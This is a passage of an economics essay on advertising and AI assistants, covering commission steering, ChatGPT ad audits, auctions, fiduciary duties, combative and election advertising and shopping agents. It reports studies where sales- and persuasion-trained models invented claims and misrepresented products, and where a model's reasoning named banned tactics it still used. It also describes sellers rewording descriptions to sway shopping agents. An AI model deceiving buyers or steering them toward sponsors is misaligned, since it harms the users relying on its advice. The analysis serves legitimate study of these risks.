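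### Laboratory instructions and live products

All these experiments gave the model a reason to favour sponsors. However, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it stated that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (OpenAI, 2026). Since the ads stay outside the answer, the closest match in the bookshop experiment is the assistant that described every book neutrally, and sponsors gained little from it.

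Other products may be more like the persuading assistant. ChatGPT's "Sponsored Agents" speak for the seller, although users choose to open them. Travel sites and online shops also run assistants that recommend what they sell, and they write the assistants' instructions.

Researchers have already designed ways to remove the border between ads and answers. In *LERA* (2026), advertisers bid for a place in a chatbot's answer. The model then gets instructions to work the winner smoothly into its next few sentences "without mentioning other brands". Qiu and Mei found no company that openly sells ads this way, but the technique requires only a few lines of instructions and no retraining.

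People outside OpenAI have begun to audit ChatGPT's ads. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, ran the largest audit. According to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*, the company entered more than 50,000 shopping-related prompts and got ads on 25.94% of them, compared with 29.45% in its earlier study of Google's AI Mode.

About one ad in seven had no connection to the topic, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. The company judged relevance by comparing the ad's meaning with that of the question and answer, so an ad could count as relevant without sharing any words with them. Irrelevant ads waste people's attention, but they also suggest that ChatGPT's targeting is much cruder than the tailored persuasion in the bookshop.

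The audit also gives some weak evidence on whether ads affect answers. When an ad appeared, ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of cases, compared with 11.53% for Google's AI Mode (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*). ChatGPT's low rate is consistent with OpenAI's promise. AI Mode's higher rate doesn't show that Google breaks any promise, because a large shop may both advertise heavily and have the most useful page on a product.

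Academic researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied who sees ads in ChatGPT by creating 91 simulated accounts to represent different kinds of people. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to see ads. In the flight experiments, models promoted sponsors more to richer users. These findings are compatible because the ChatGPT study looked at who sees separate ads, while the flight experiments looked at what models recommend in their answers.

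By August 2026, OpenAI had changed its ad rules four times since March and had begun to allow some health and finance ads (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). Advertisers can also target particular people using an email address, a phone number or an identifier from their phone, though most users probably don't know this (Cox, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, 2026).

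So far, visits from ChatGPT ads seem to be worth less to shops than visits from Google search ads. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that they bring in $0.89 each, compared with $2.45 for the search ads. Neither figure measures how much the ads increased sales. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the bookshop, where an assistant that argued for the sponsor more than doubled the sponsor's share of choices.

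To test whether advertising influences an assistant's answers, auditors could ask the same questions on plans with and without ads, and compare the answers about a company before and after it starts to advertise. Counting ads and citations can't settle the question. Auditors would need to repeat each question many times, because answers vary by chance, and include companies that never advertise as a comparison. Raters who don't know which companies are paying should also judge the descriptions of every product in an answer, because much of the difference in the bookshop was in how the models described unsponsored books.

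## When the deployer's objective departs from the audience's interest

A company doesn't always gain by steering users toward the product that earns it more. Users who get poor advice may leave, and the company then loses what it would have earned from them later. Whether the risk of losing users keeps the advice honest depends on a few quantities.

### A model of steering

Suppose an assistant can recommend either of two lamps. Lamp A would give the user a surplus of $10 and pay the deployer a commission of $1. Lamp B would give the user $6 and the deployer $5. The deployer therefore earns $4 more now by steering the user to lamp B.

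A user who stays is worth $30 in future business. If steering makes an extra 10% of users leave, the deployer loses an average of $3 per user, which is less than the $4 it gains from steering. If an extra 20% leave, the loss is $6 and steering is unprofitable. The deployer breaks even when an extra 13.3% leave.

The user and the deployer together gain $11 whichever lamp the assistant picks, so steering moves $4 from the user to the deployer. If the two sellers also earn the same after commission, total surplus doesn't change.

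Users leave because of steering only if three things happen. They have to discover that the lamp was a poor choice, blame the assistant for it, and have somewhere better to go. Steering pays if

c_B − c_A > n × b × g × V

where c_A and c_B are the two commissions, n is the share of users who discover that the choice was poor, b is the share of those who blame the assistant, g is the share of those who have a better alternative, and V is the future business from a user who stays. If 60% discover it, half of them blame the assistant and half of those can go elsewhere, 15% leave. That costs the deployer $4.50, so honest advice pays, but only just. Halving any one of the three shares cuts the cost to $2.25 and makes steering profitable.

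The break-even point is the same for a deployer that steers every time. Suppose a user who gets honest advice makes 30 purchases on average before leaving, which earns the deployer $30. A deployer that always steers earns $5 a purchase, so it earns the same $30 from a user who makes only six purchases before leaving.

Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, derive a similar condition for shopping searches. In their example, a site earns an extra commission for ranking expensive headphones first and suffers a loss if the user is dissatisfied. If the commission is smaller than the loss, the site has a reason to follow the user's request. If it is larger, the site puts the expensive pair first whatever the user types, so wording the request more carefully doesn't help.

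A search on a real shopping site for headsets with a maximum price of $19 returned a $21 item as the second result. Sorting the results by price put a charging cord first, and headphones didn't outnumber other accessories until the seventh page. Poor software could explain both problems, and a user would have trouble telling it apart from a conflict of interest.

### Where interests diverge and where they coincide

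The gain from steering depends on how commissions relate to fit. If the lamp that suits the user best also pays the highest commission, as Nelson's argument about advertisers suggests it might, there is no conflict. The danger arises when commissions reflect something other than fit, such as a high profit margin.

The other conditions reduce what the deployer loses by steering users toward a poor choice. If quality is hard to verify, few users discover that they chose poorly. Those who do will blame bad luck or the manufacturer if they can't detect the influence. Users with few alternatives stay even when they are unhappy, and if the relationship was going to be short anyway, the deployer loses little when they leave.

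The deployer's interests match the audience's under the opposite conditions, and one condition that holds strongly enough can make up for the absence of the others. For example, a deployer that earns the same fee on every product has no reason to favor lamp B, even if users would never notice. But it still has a reason to recommend buying a lamp to someone who doesn't need one.

| Product | How commissions relate to fit | Can users judge the choice? | Future business and alternatives |
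|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Loosely | They know whether they liked the book, but not whether they would have preferred another | Frequent purchases, many shops |
| Flights | A percentage commission favours expensive tickets | Yes, if they compare prices | Occasional purchases, many rival sites |
| Payday loans | The most profitable loan may be the worst for the borrower | Often only after months of repayments | Urgent need, few alternatives |
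| Supplements | Profit margins have little to do with whether a pill works | Hardly ever | Regular purchases, many sellers |

The model predicts small losses on books, but they may continue for a long time because a reader who enjoys a sponsored novel has no reason to suspect that she would have liked another more. With flights, the loss can be hundreds of dollars, but customers can easily discover it by checking a rival site, so a travel company that values repeat customers should be careful. The language models in the flight experiments still favoured expensive sponsored tickets, but the tests did not penalise them for losing customers.

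For payday loans, almost every condition favors steering. Supplements differ because customers may keep buying them for years, which would normally protect those customers. But supplements are credence goods, meaning buyers can't judge their quality even after using them, so n is close to zero and so is the cost of steering. The deployer therefore gains from recommending a useless pill even if it earns only a cent more on that pill than on a useful one.

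Users therefore most need protection from steering with some health and finance products. Southern reported that OpenAI now accepts some ads in both categories, though it shows them outside ChatGPT's answers.

### How the objective enters an AI system

The most direct way to give an assistant a commercial objective is to write it into the instructions, as researchers did in the bookshop and flight experiments. An auditor who obtains the instructions can see the objective, but other methods leave less of a record.

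*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes how a deployer could influence an assistant's answer through the material it reads. Many assistants search for relevant documents before answering. If someone asks about running shoes under $100, the deployer could add a document from a new shoe company that paid to appear beside established brands. The assistant might then accurately summarise everything it read, but the selection of documents would be biased. Wu and Bao propose that systems record which source contributed to each part of an answer.

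Auction rules also contain an objective. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed an auction that places ready-made, labelled ads between the paragraphs of a finished answer. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines and never see the conversation. The design has advantages for users because the platform can check each ad in advance and the ads don't change the wording of the answer.

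The paper aims to maximise "social welfare", which it defines as "the sum of advertiser and platform utilities". The platform receives what the advertiser pays, so the payment cancels out and the sum is just the value of the ads to advertisers. Suppose the sales of lamps A and B are worth $1 and $5 to their advertisers, the same amounts they are willing to pay the deployer. By the paper's definition, lamp B is better by $4. If we also count the value to the user, the lamps are tied at $11, and lamp A would be better if lamp B were worth a dollar less to the user.

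The payment rule also leaves out harm to readers. Xu and colleagues use a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays for the harm its presence does to the other participants. The participants are advertisers, so a winner pays for displacing a rival but not for misleading or annoying the reader. The auction does favour ads that fit the surrounding text, which partly protects readers, but an ad for a useless supplement can still fit a paragraph about supplements.

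Osmundson reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) that ChatGPT's ad auctions use a language model to infer the user's intent. The auction results therefore also depend on what that model has learned to treat as a good match.

Companies train assistants partly on users' reactions to earlier answers. Wu and Bao warn that if some of those answers contained unmarked sponsored text, the model may learn to favour the sponsor and continue after the sponsor stops paying. Deleting the sponsored text from the training data may instead teach the model to make things up, because the users' replies then refer to something that is missing.

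### Training a model to win sales

A deployer can also train a model directly on clicks or sales, as Meta did with its ad-writing tool. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training makes a model less honest. They gave two small open-weight models descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and had each write competing sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the pitches, and each model was trained to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Neither version rewarded dishonesty as such.

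| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on choices | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on choices | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on choices and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

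In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Misrepresentation increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is a percentage-point gain in contests won, and the two figures come from different versions of the training. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, training added only one to five misleading pitches, so chance could explain any one of the increases. Misleading pitches increased in all four cases, but the Qwen model's sales hardly improved, so it isn't clear that deception won customers.

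Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They used records of old London criminal trials to set up a task where one model, the prosecutor, tried to convince another, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims it invented. Apart from a small bonus for the right format, the training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief.

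After training, the smaller of two models changed a sceptical juror's belief by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49, on a scale where 1 is certainty of guilt. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when persuading someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks that weren't part of their training.

Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to go with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest. The juror was also a language model and may have been easier to fool than a person. In the British experiments on political persuasion, telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive to people.

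Wei and colleagues then tried to make the prosecutor model more honest. Instructing it not to use certain tactics and training it on honest examples helped at first, but the effect faded as persuasion training continued. Its written reasoning correctly identified the prohibited tactics, but the model still used them. Teaching it to recognise invented claims made it very good at doing so, but hardly reduced its use of dishonest tactics.

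Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers subtracted points for each prohibited tactic, the models used less than half as many, but they also became much less persuasive than models trained only to win. In economic terms, the penalty is a tax on harm. It reduces only the harm that the judge, here another language model, can detect, and misleading statements were harder to reduce than pressure.

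There is some evidence that a company can train a model to sell without these effects, but it comes from a company that sells such a model. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested his company's sales agent, Javo, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The company trained Javo to prefer replies that had led toward a purchase and to avoid claims missing from a shop's catalogue. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than without an agent. Returns and complaints didn't rise, and human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies.

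In a simulated sales test, leaving out the training on honesty and shop rules raised the agent's score only from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10. This suggests that honesty reduces sales only slightly, which would be good news if it held generally. But Tannenbaum reports no independent statistical review. The revenue results also need explaining, because Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than an agent using a leading general model but only 10% more than no agent, so the leading model seems to have reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%.

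### Why an A/B test can't recognise steering

A company can end up with an assistant that sells whatever pays most without writing down that objective or training the assistant on it. It can run an A/B test, in which it tries several versions of the assistant on random groups of users and keeps the one that earns the most.

Suppose the current assistant sells lamp A to 50 of every 100 users, which earns the company a total of $50 in commission and gives users a total of $500 in surplus. The company tests two new versions, each of which moves 25 of the buyers to a lamp that pays $5 per sale, so it sees the same 50 sales and $150 in commission for both. In one version, the new lamp suits those 25 buyers better and gives them $12 each, which raises the users' total surplus to $550. In the other, the new lamp is lamp B, and the total falls to $400.

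The test can even lead a company to adopt steering that loses it money. If steering gains $4 per user but makes an extra 20% of users leave over the next year, at a loss of $6 per user, the company loses $2 per user overall. A two-week test will record the gain and almost none of the loss.

Longer tests help, as does measuring outcomes other than sales. Tannenbaum's study tracked returns, cancellations and complaints, and counted a sales gain as a success only if none of them rose beyond a set limit. These measures can detect a lamp that arrives broken, but they are unlikely to detect that a working lamp suits the buyer less well than another would, and they reveal almost nothing about a supplement.

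In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) tries to measure steering directly in travel assistants. One language model, instructed to maximise commission, writes a message recommending a package of flights and a hotel. Another model plays the traveller and reads either this message or a plain statement of the price, the commission rate and the extras. It rates how well the package fits, how risky it seems, how far it trusts the message and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula uses these ratings to adjust the package's value and determine whether the traveller accepts. The message can change the value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, or $100 on a $2,000 budget.

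The traveller and the package are the same in both cases, so a better match can't explain any difference in acceptance. Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or 11 extra bookings, when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model the increase was 3.50 points, or five bookings, which was too few to rule out chance. In a larger follow-up test with Llama, the increase was 2.96 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

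These figures don't measure how often a real assistant steers real travellers. Liu chose cases close to the point where a message could change the decision, so the effect is larger than it would be among travellers in general. The audit also holds the package fixed, so it leaves out what may be the main form of steering, choosing a different package in the first place.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the plain statement differs from the sales message in length and style and always reveals the commission, so part of the gap may come from ordinary sales language or from the disclosure. Liu's simulator can instruct the assistant to maximise the traveller's welfare, but the main test doesn't use that setting. Comparing the messages and packages the same model produces under the two instructions would show more clearly what the commercial objective changes.

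### A duty of loyalty

One way to address the objective itself is to make the deployer a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act in another person's interest, as a trustee must. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies whose assistants people rely on over long periods owe those people duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The company controls how the assistant behaves, users can't check whether it works in their interest, and its design encourages them to trust that it does.

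A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from recommending lamp B for its commission, even if few users would leave over it. The duty could therefore protect supplement buyers, whom the threat of lost business doesn't protect. A user also wouldn't need to prove that a pill had failed to work, because the company could breach the duty without harming anyone. Lange holds that a company with a conflict of interest must eliminate it, neutralise it or stop providing the service.

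Whether the duty applies depends partly on how long people use the assistant and how much they tell it. A general assistant that someone has used for months would qualify, in Lange's view, but a travel bot that helps with one booking might not. Yet a deployer has the least to lose by steering users when the relationship is short, so the duty could be missing where users need it. A legislature could close this gap by applying the duty to advice about purchases, regardless of how long the relationship lasts.

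Lange builds on Jack Balkin's 2016 proposal to treat digital service companies as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that these would conflict with a duty to users if the business depends on advertising. The objection is serious for an assistant that earns commissions. But it counts more against a vague duty than against a specific rule, such as a ban on letting commissions affect recommendations, because directors have to obey the law even when it reduces profits.

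### Promises and audits

Companies can also commit to limits on their own conduct. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also states that the company doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. If OpenAI fully kept the promise about answers, it couldn't use them to steer users on behalf of paying advertisers.

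The system's design partly supports the promise. EconoTimes reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, so a failure in the ad service doesn't delay an answer. But ads would still influence answers if OpenAI tested two versions of the answering model and kept the one that brought in more ad revenue. OpenAI could make the promise more complete by also committing not to use ad revenue to choose between versions of the model.

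Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, points to OpenAI's statement that it may add new "formats, objectives and buying models", and considers this a very large loophole. OpenAI's promise about answers still applies, but a new way of earning money may not count as an ad. According to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI was building tools for buying products inside ChatGPT. A fee on those purchases might fall outside that promise, though not outside OpenAI's broader statement that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

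Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* goes further and promises no ads, no influence from advertisers and no product placements that users didn't ask for. In its example, when a user has trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can look for the cause, while one with ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would encourage the company to maximise the time people spend with Claude. In the lamp model, refusing all payments from sellers reduces both commissions to zero, which removes the gain from steering in every market, including supplements.

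Anthropic also writes that it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit this approach, so the promise isn't permanent. It also covers only conversations with Anthropic's own product. A travel company that builds its assistant on a Claude model becomes the deployer and can set a different objective. The flight experiments imitated that situation, and Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

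A company that breaks a public promise to consumers may be guilty of deception under American law, but the law can be enforced only if someone discovers the breach. Outsiders can study who sees ads, as Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa did in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). Auditing the answers is harder, and outsiders can't see the instructions, the training rewards or the measures used to pick the winner of an A/B test. An auditor with access to those could find a commercial objective without inferring it from thousands of answers.

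Audits matter most where users can't judge a product for themselves. If steering a user to a useless pill earns the deployer an extra $4 and no user notices, the deployer's only cost is the penalty if an auditor catches it. If auditors catch one case in 100, the penalty has to exceed $400 per case caught to make steering unprofitable.

### Reputation and subscriptions

Companies can reply that they already have enough to lose, because a journalist may expose steering that users don't notice. Suppose a deployer gains $4 million by steering a million users, but a scandal would drive away 20% of them and cost it $6 million in future business. Steering then pays only if the chance of a scandal is below two in three. A large, closely watched company may therefore stay honest even if most users could never detect the steering themselves.

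Trust can also attract customers. Qiu and Mei argue that platforms able to measure commercial influence in their systems are better placed to keep the trust that brings users back. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), which warns about assistants taking payments for recommending hotels and airlines, similarly predicts that companies will need trust to sell subscriptions. It calls for commitments that outsiders can verify.

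The bookshop evidence suggests that reputation works poorly without outside scrutiny. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuading assistant reported any bias. If half of that 22% had left, a deployer with the lamp model's figures would have lost $3.30 per user but still gained overall from steering. Reputation is also a weaker check for small companies that no journalist is watching and for credence goods, where even a journalist would need medical evidence to show that a recommendation was bad.

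Subscriptions remove the conflict over which lamp to recommend, because the company earns the same monthly fee whichever lamp the person buys. But they create a conflict over how much people use the assistant and how long they keep paying. Lange argues that a company can breach its duty of loyalty if it trains an assistant to improve engagement, retention or satisfaction scores. An assistant can raise these scores by flattering people or encouraging them to depend on it. Anthropic's observation that the most useful conversation may be a short one is therefore also a warning to companies that rely on subscriptions, including Anthropic.

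The conflict also depends on how the company charges. Under a flat fee, heavy users pay the same as light users but cost more to serve, so the most profitable subscriber may be one who keeps paying and rarely uses the assistant. A company that charges by the amount of text earns more from long answers than from short ones. A company with both free and paid plans has its own product to promote. Wu and Bao note that assistants already advertise their premium plans prominently, and a company that promises to take no money from advertisers can still steer users toward its own upgrade.

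## Rival advertisers with the same tools

An AI tool that helps one lamp shop win customers from another loses much of its value once the other shop has the same tool. Marshall called advertising combative when it only moves buyers between firms. According to Bagwell, Arthur Pigou stressed that much advertising is combative and therefore wasteful. Firms may keep paying for it even when they would all be better off if they all stopped.

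### Two shops and one set of buyers

Suppose two shops share a town's 1,000 lamp buyers equally and earn $25 on each lamp. A campaign costs $4,000 and wins 200 buyers from the other shop if that shop does nothing. If both shops run a campaign, each still has 500 buyers.

| | Shop 2 doesn't advertise | Shop 2 advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 doesn't advertise | Each earns $12,500 | Shop 1 earns $7,500, Shop 2 earns $13,500 |
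| Shop 1 advertises | Shop 1 earns $13,500, Shop 2 earns $7,500 | Each earns $8,500 |

A shop earns $1,000 more by advertising, whatever its rival does. So both advertise, and each keeps the 500 buyers it already had but ends up $4,000 poorer than if neither had advertised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, even though both would do better if neither did.

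The shops would gain from an agreement to stop, but competition law may forbid one. Buyers wouldn't necessarily benefit either, since eyeglasses cost more in the American states that banned ads for them. Firms that expect to compete again next year might hold back without an agreement. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Role of Information in Setting Advertising Budgets*, Corfman and Lehmann had people set advertising budgets in a game of this kind. The participants were generally competitive, but their choices also depended on their opponent's last move and on whether they expected the rivalry to continue.

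The table holds the price of a lamp fixed. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory of Combative Advertising*, let prices change. In their model, two brands sit at opposite ends of a line, and a buyer's place on the line shows which brand suits her better. Ads pull buyers toward the brand that runs them. If production costs nothing and both brands advertise equally, the setup implies a price of

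p = t ÷ m

where t is how much buyers mind getting a brand that doesn't suit them, and m is how many buyers stand in the middle of the line, compared with 1 when nobody advertises. Buyers in the middle like both brands equally, so a small price cut wins them over. Suppose t is $10. If the ads turn undecided buyers into loyal ones and reduce m to 0.8, the price rises from $10 to $12.50. If each brand's ads mainly weaken loyalty to the other brand and m rises to 1.25, the price falls to $8.

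Combative advertising can lead to a price war, and a laboratory experiment by Chen and colleagues supported this possibility. In such a market, higher advertising costs can raise profits, because firms advertise less and then compete less on price. Cheaper AI-made ads could lead firms to advertise more and compete harder on price, which would reduce their profits and benefit buyers.

### When campaigns become cheaper

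AI reduces the waste in each campaign, but it also gives both shops a reason to run more campaigns. Suppose a shop's second campaign would win 100 more buyers, worth $2,500 in total, its third 50 more, and its fourth 25 more. Suppose also that the rival's campaigns win buyers back at the same rate. Each shop runs every campaign that earns more than it costs.

| Cost of a campaign | Campaigns per shop | Spending per shop | Profit per shop |
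|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 | $8,500 |
| $2,400 | 2 | $4,800 | $7,700 |
| $1,000 | 3 | $3,000 | $9,500 |

Each shop spends more and earns less than before when the cost falls to $2,400, but spends less and earns more when it falls to $1,000. Each shop sells 500 lamps throughout, while the town sees six campaigns instead of two.

AI also lowers the cost of making an ad more than the cost of showing it. Suppose $2,000 of the original $4,000 went to making the campaign and $2,000 to ad space, and the local platform has room for only two campaigns. If AI cuts the production cost to zero, each shop wants a second campaign, because it would bring in $2,500 and the space costs $2,000. They bid the price of space up to $2,500. Each shop then spends $1,500 less than before, the platform collects $500 more from each, and the town sees no more ads. Most of what the shops pay for space is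 a transfer to the platform, so the loss to society is smaller than the shops' combative spending.

### Attention as a shared resource

Ads can compete for attention even when the sellers aren't rivals. Someone who gets a letter from a dentist is less likely to open one from a lamp shop. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) compares attention to a fishery open to anyone, where each fisher leaves fewer fish for the others but doesn't bear their loss.

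In their model, people can't tell what a message offers until they open it, so they open some at random. Senders join in, the most profitable first, until the last one only breaks even:

(φ ÷ n) × π(n) = γ

Here φ is the number of messages a person opens, n is the number that arrive, π(n) is what the last sender earns if the person opens its message, and γ is the cost of sending one. Suppose Ann opens up to ten messages a day. The most profitable sender earns $1.98 if she opens its message, and each sender after that earns 2 cents less than the one before. Ann gets half as much from opening a message as its sender does.

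| Cost of sending a message | Messages Ann receives | Chance that she opens each | Senders' total spending | Ann's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | 5 | 100% | $9.50 | $4.85 |
| $1.80 | 10 | 100% | $18.00 | $9.45 |
| $0.80 | 20 | 50% | $16.00 | $8.95 |
| $0.20 | 50 | 20% | $10.00 | $7.45 |
| $0.05 | 80 | 12.5% | $4.00 | $5.95 |

Cheaper messages help Ann at first because she hears from more sellers. Once she receives more than she opens, each further drop in cost adds worse offers to her mailbox and makes the good ones harder to find. Total spending on messages also rises at first and then falls, so lower advertising budgets don't show that people are losing less to advertising. The example understates the harm from cheap messages because it assumes Ann keeps opening ten. In the full model, she would open fewer as their average quality fell.

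A tax on sending can repair much of this. If a message costs 5 cents to send and the sender pays a 75-cent tax on it, Ann again receives 20 messages. Her benefit rises by $3. The senders' profits fall from $7.90 to $1.90, but the tax raises $15, more than enough to compensate them. Anderson and de Palma prove that a small tax raises total surplus whenever people leave some messages unopened, and that a small subsidy raises it when people would open more messages than they get. In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004), Van Zandt adds that a higher sending cost moves the work of screening from receivers to senders, who know what their messages contain.

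### Do ad auctions charge for attention?

An ad auction charges the winner for displacing a rival bidder, but not for making people less likely to notice the other ads on the page or for tiring readers so that they ignore ads elsewhere. Whether anyone accounts for these effects depends mostly on how many ads the platform decides to show.

A platform has some reason to limit the number of ads it shows, because too many drive people away and make each slot worth less. Anderson and de Palma contrast this with a mailbox, which has no owner selling access. But people divide their time among many sites and apps, and Anderson and Peitz (2023) show in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity* that a small platform bears less of the congestion its ads cause and therefore shows more of them. When a new platform enters, every platform can become more cluttered, and people may end up worse off despite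 having more choice. A new AI assistant with ads could have this effect. Auctions therefore charge advertisers for only part of the attention they use, and that part is smallest where many small platforms share an audience.

Sending email costs almost nothing. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. One network of hijacked computers could send 10 billion messages a day. A charge of a penny per message, of the kind Bill Gates once suggested, would have brought the cost of sending them to $100 million a day.

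Social media posts and product reviews have no price either. A lamp shop can raise its rating by posting 50 fake reviews, but if its rival does the same, their gains cancel out as the campaigns did, and buyers can no longer learn much from the real reviews. AI lets both shops word every review differently, which makes the fakes harder to filter out. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a theoretical paper on content markets, finds that cheaper AI content can lower total welfare even though prices fall, if the clutter does enough harm.

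Economists have proposed several ways to add a price:

- *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) calls for a tax on companies that capture attention, similar to the one French airports charge airlines for noise. It would require a scale for measuring how much attention each service takes, which doesn't yet exist.
- Loder, van Alstyne and Wash, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications*, object that a tax stops some useful messages and lets through harmful ones whose senders can afford it. They would have each recipient name a sum that a stranger must put at risk to send a first message.
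- A register of people who refuse sales calls, like the American Do Not Call list, in effect lets each person choose between a price of zero and an infinite one. Anderson and de Palma find that such a list beats a total ban, but that too many people join it, because they ignore the sellers' lost profits. That is a flaw only if we judge by total surplus. The people who join do so because it makes them better off.

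### Elections as a fixed prize

Election ads compete for a fixed number of seats, whereas lamp ads can bring in new buyers. In a standard model of contests that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the messages. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of what winning is worth to them, whatever a message costs. If a seat is worth $40 million to each side, each spends $10 million, which buys 10 million messages at $1 each or 100 million at 10 cents. At the lower price, voters receive ten times as many messages, but each side still spends $10 million and still has a one-half chance of winning. Real campaigns differ from the model because donors limit their budgets and some messages persuade better than others.

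The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in the United States with a large volume of AI-made ads. Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The $187 million was about 1.6% of the $11.6 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the cycle, as reported in TV Technology's *Study: 2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend*.

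The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, followed the growth during the year.

| Date in 2026 | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |

The October figures come from Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and the earlier ones from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The count includes ads made only partly with AI. It is also an underestimate, because the researchers identified ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own inspection, and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. By September, 69% of the ads they had found, accounting for 78% of the spending, didn't disclose the use of AI. In October, over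 70% of the videos had no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

These sums are mainly what sponsors paid to show the ads, so we can't learn much from them about how much AI saved in production. They also don't show that the ads changed any votes. But one party accounted for 83% of spending in September and the other for 14%, which suggests that the two sides weren't using the tools equally. In the table of two shops, unequal use is the case in which one side gains at the other's expense.

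The measures economists use for purchases such as lamps don't work for votes. Consumer surplus depends on the price a buyer pays, but a voter pays nothing and gets the candidate she picks only if enough other people pick the same one. The winner governs everyone, including those who voted against. One vote almost never decides the result, so a voter loses little by choosing carelessly, and her choice is weaker evidence of what she wants than a $30 purchase. Adding up what people would pay for each outcome would also give rich voters more weight than poor ones. And a candidate's victory can't be counted as a gain to society the way a firm's profit can, because the other candidate has lost the same seat.

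A better standard might be whether ads leave voters with more accurate beliefs, or whether people vote as they would if they knew the facts. By that standard, two campaigns can do harm even if their effects on the result cancel out. If each side's fabricated video misleads the same number of voters, the result stays the same, but both groups believe something false. Two accurate campaigns could also cancel out, yet leave voters better informed.

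### Agents that shop for the buyer

As AI lowers the cost of advertising, buyers can use AI to read more of it. An AI agent that shops for Ann can open all 80 of her messages and compare the offers, so the congestion in the earlier table disappears. Whether she gains depends on how the agent chooses and how sellers respond to it.

AI agents respond to some of the cues that ads use to influence people. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sponsored tags, list position and promotional wording changed which products and tools agents chose. When Amine Allouah and colleagues tested shopping agents in a mock online store in 2025, the agents favoured products in the top row and those endorsed by the platform, but penalised those tagged as sponsored. Small changes to a product's description could also greatly increase its share of the agents' purchases.

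Sellers who learn this can use it as a new form of combative advertising. A lamp shop that rewrites its description to suit agents gains sales, but if every shop does the same, they may all end up with no more sales than before and descriptions that are less useful to human readers. Unlike ads aimed at people, these descriptions may be read by one model that millions of buyers use, so wording that sways it once can sway it in all their purchases.

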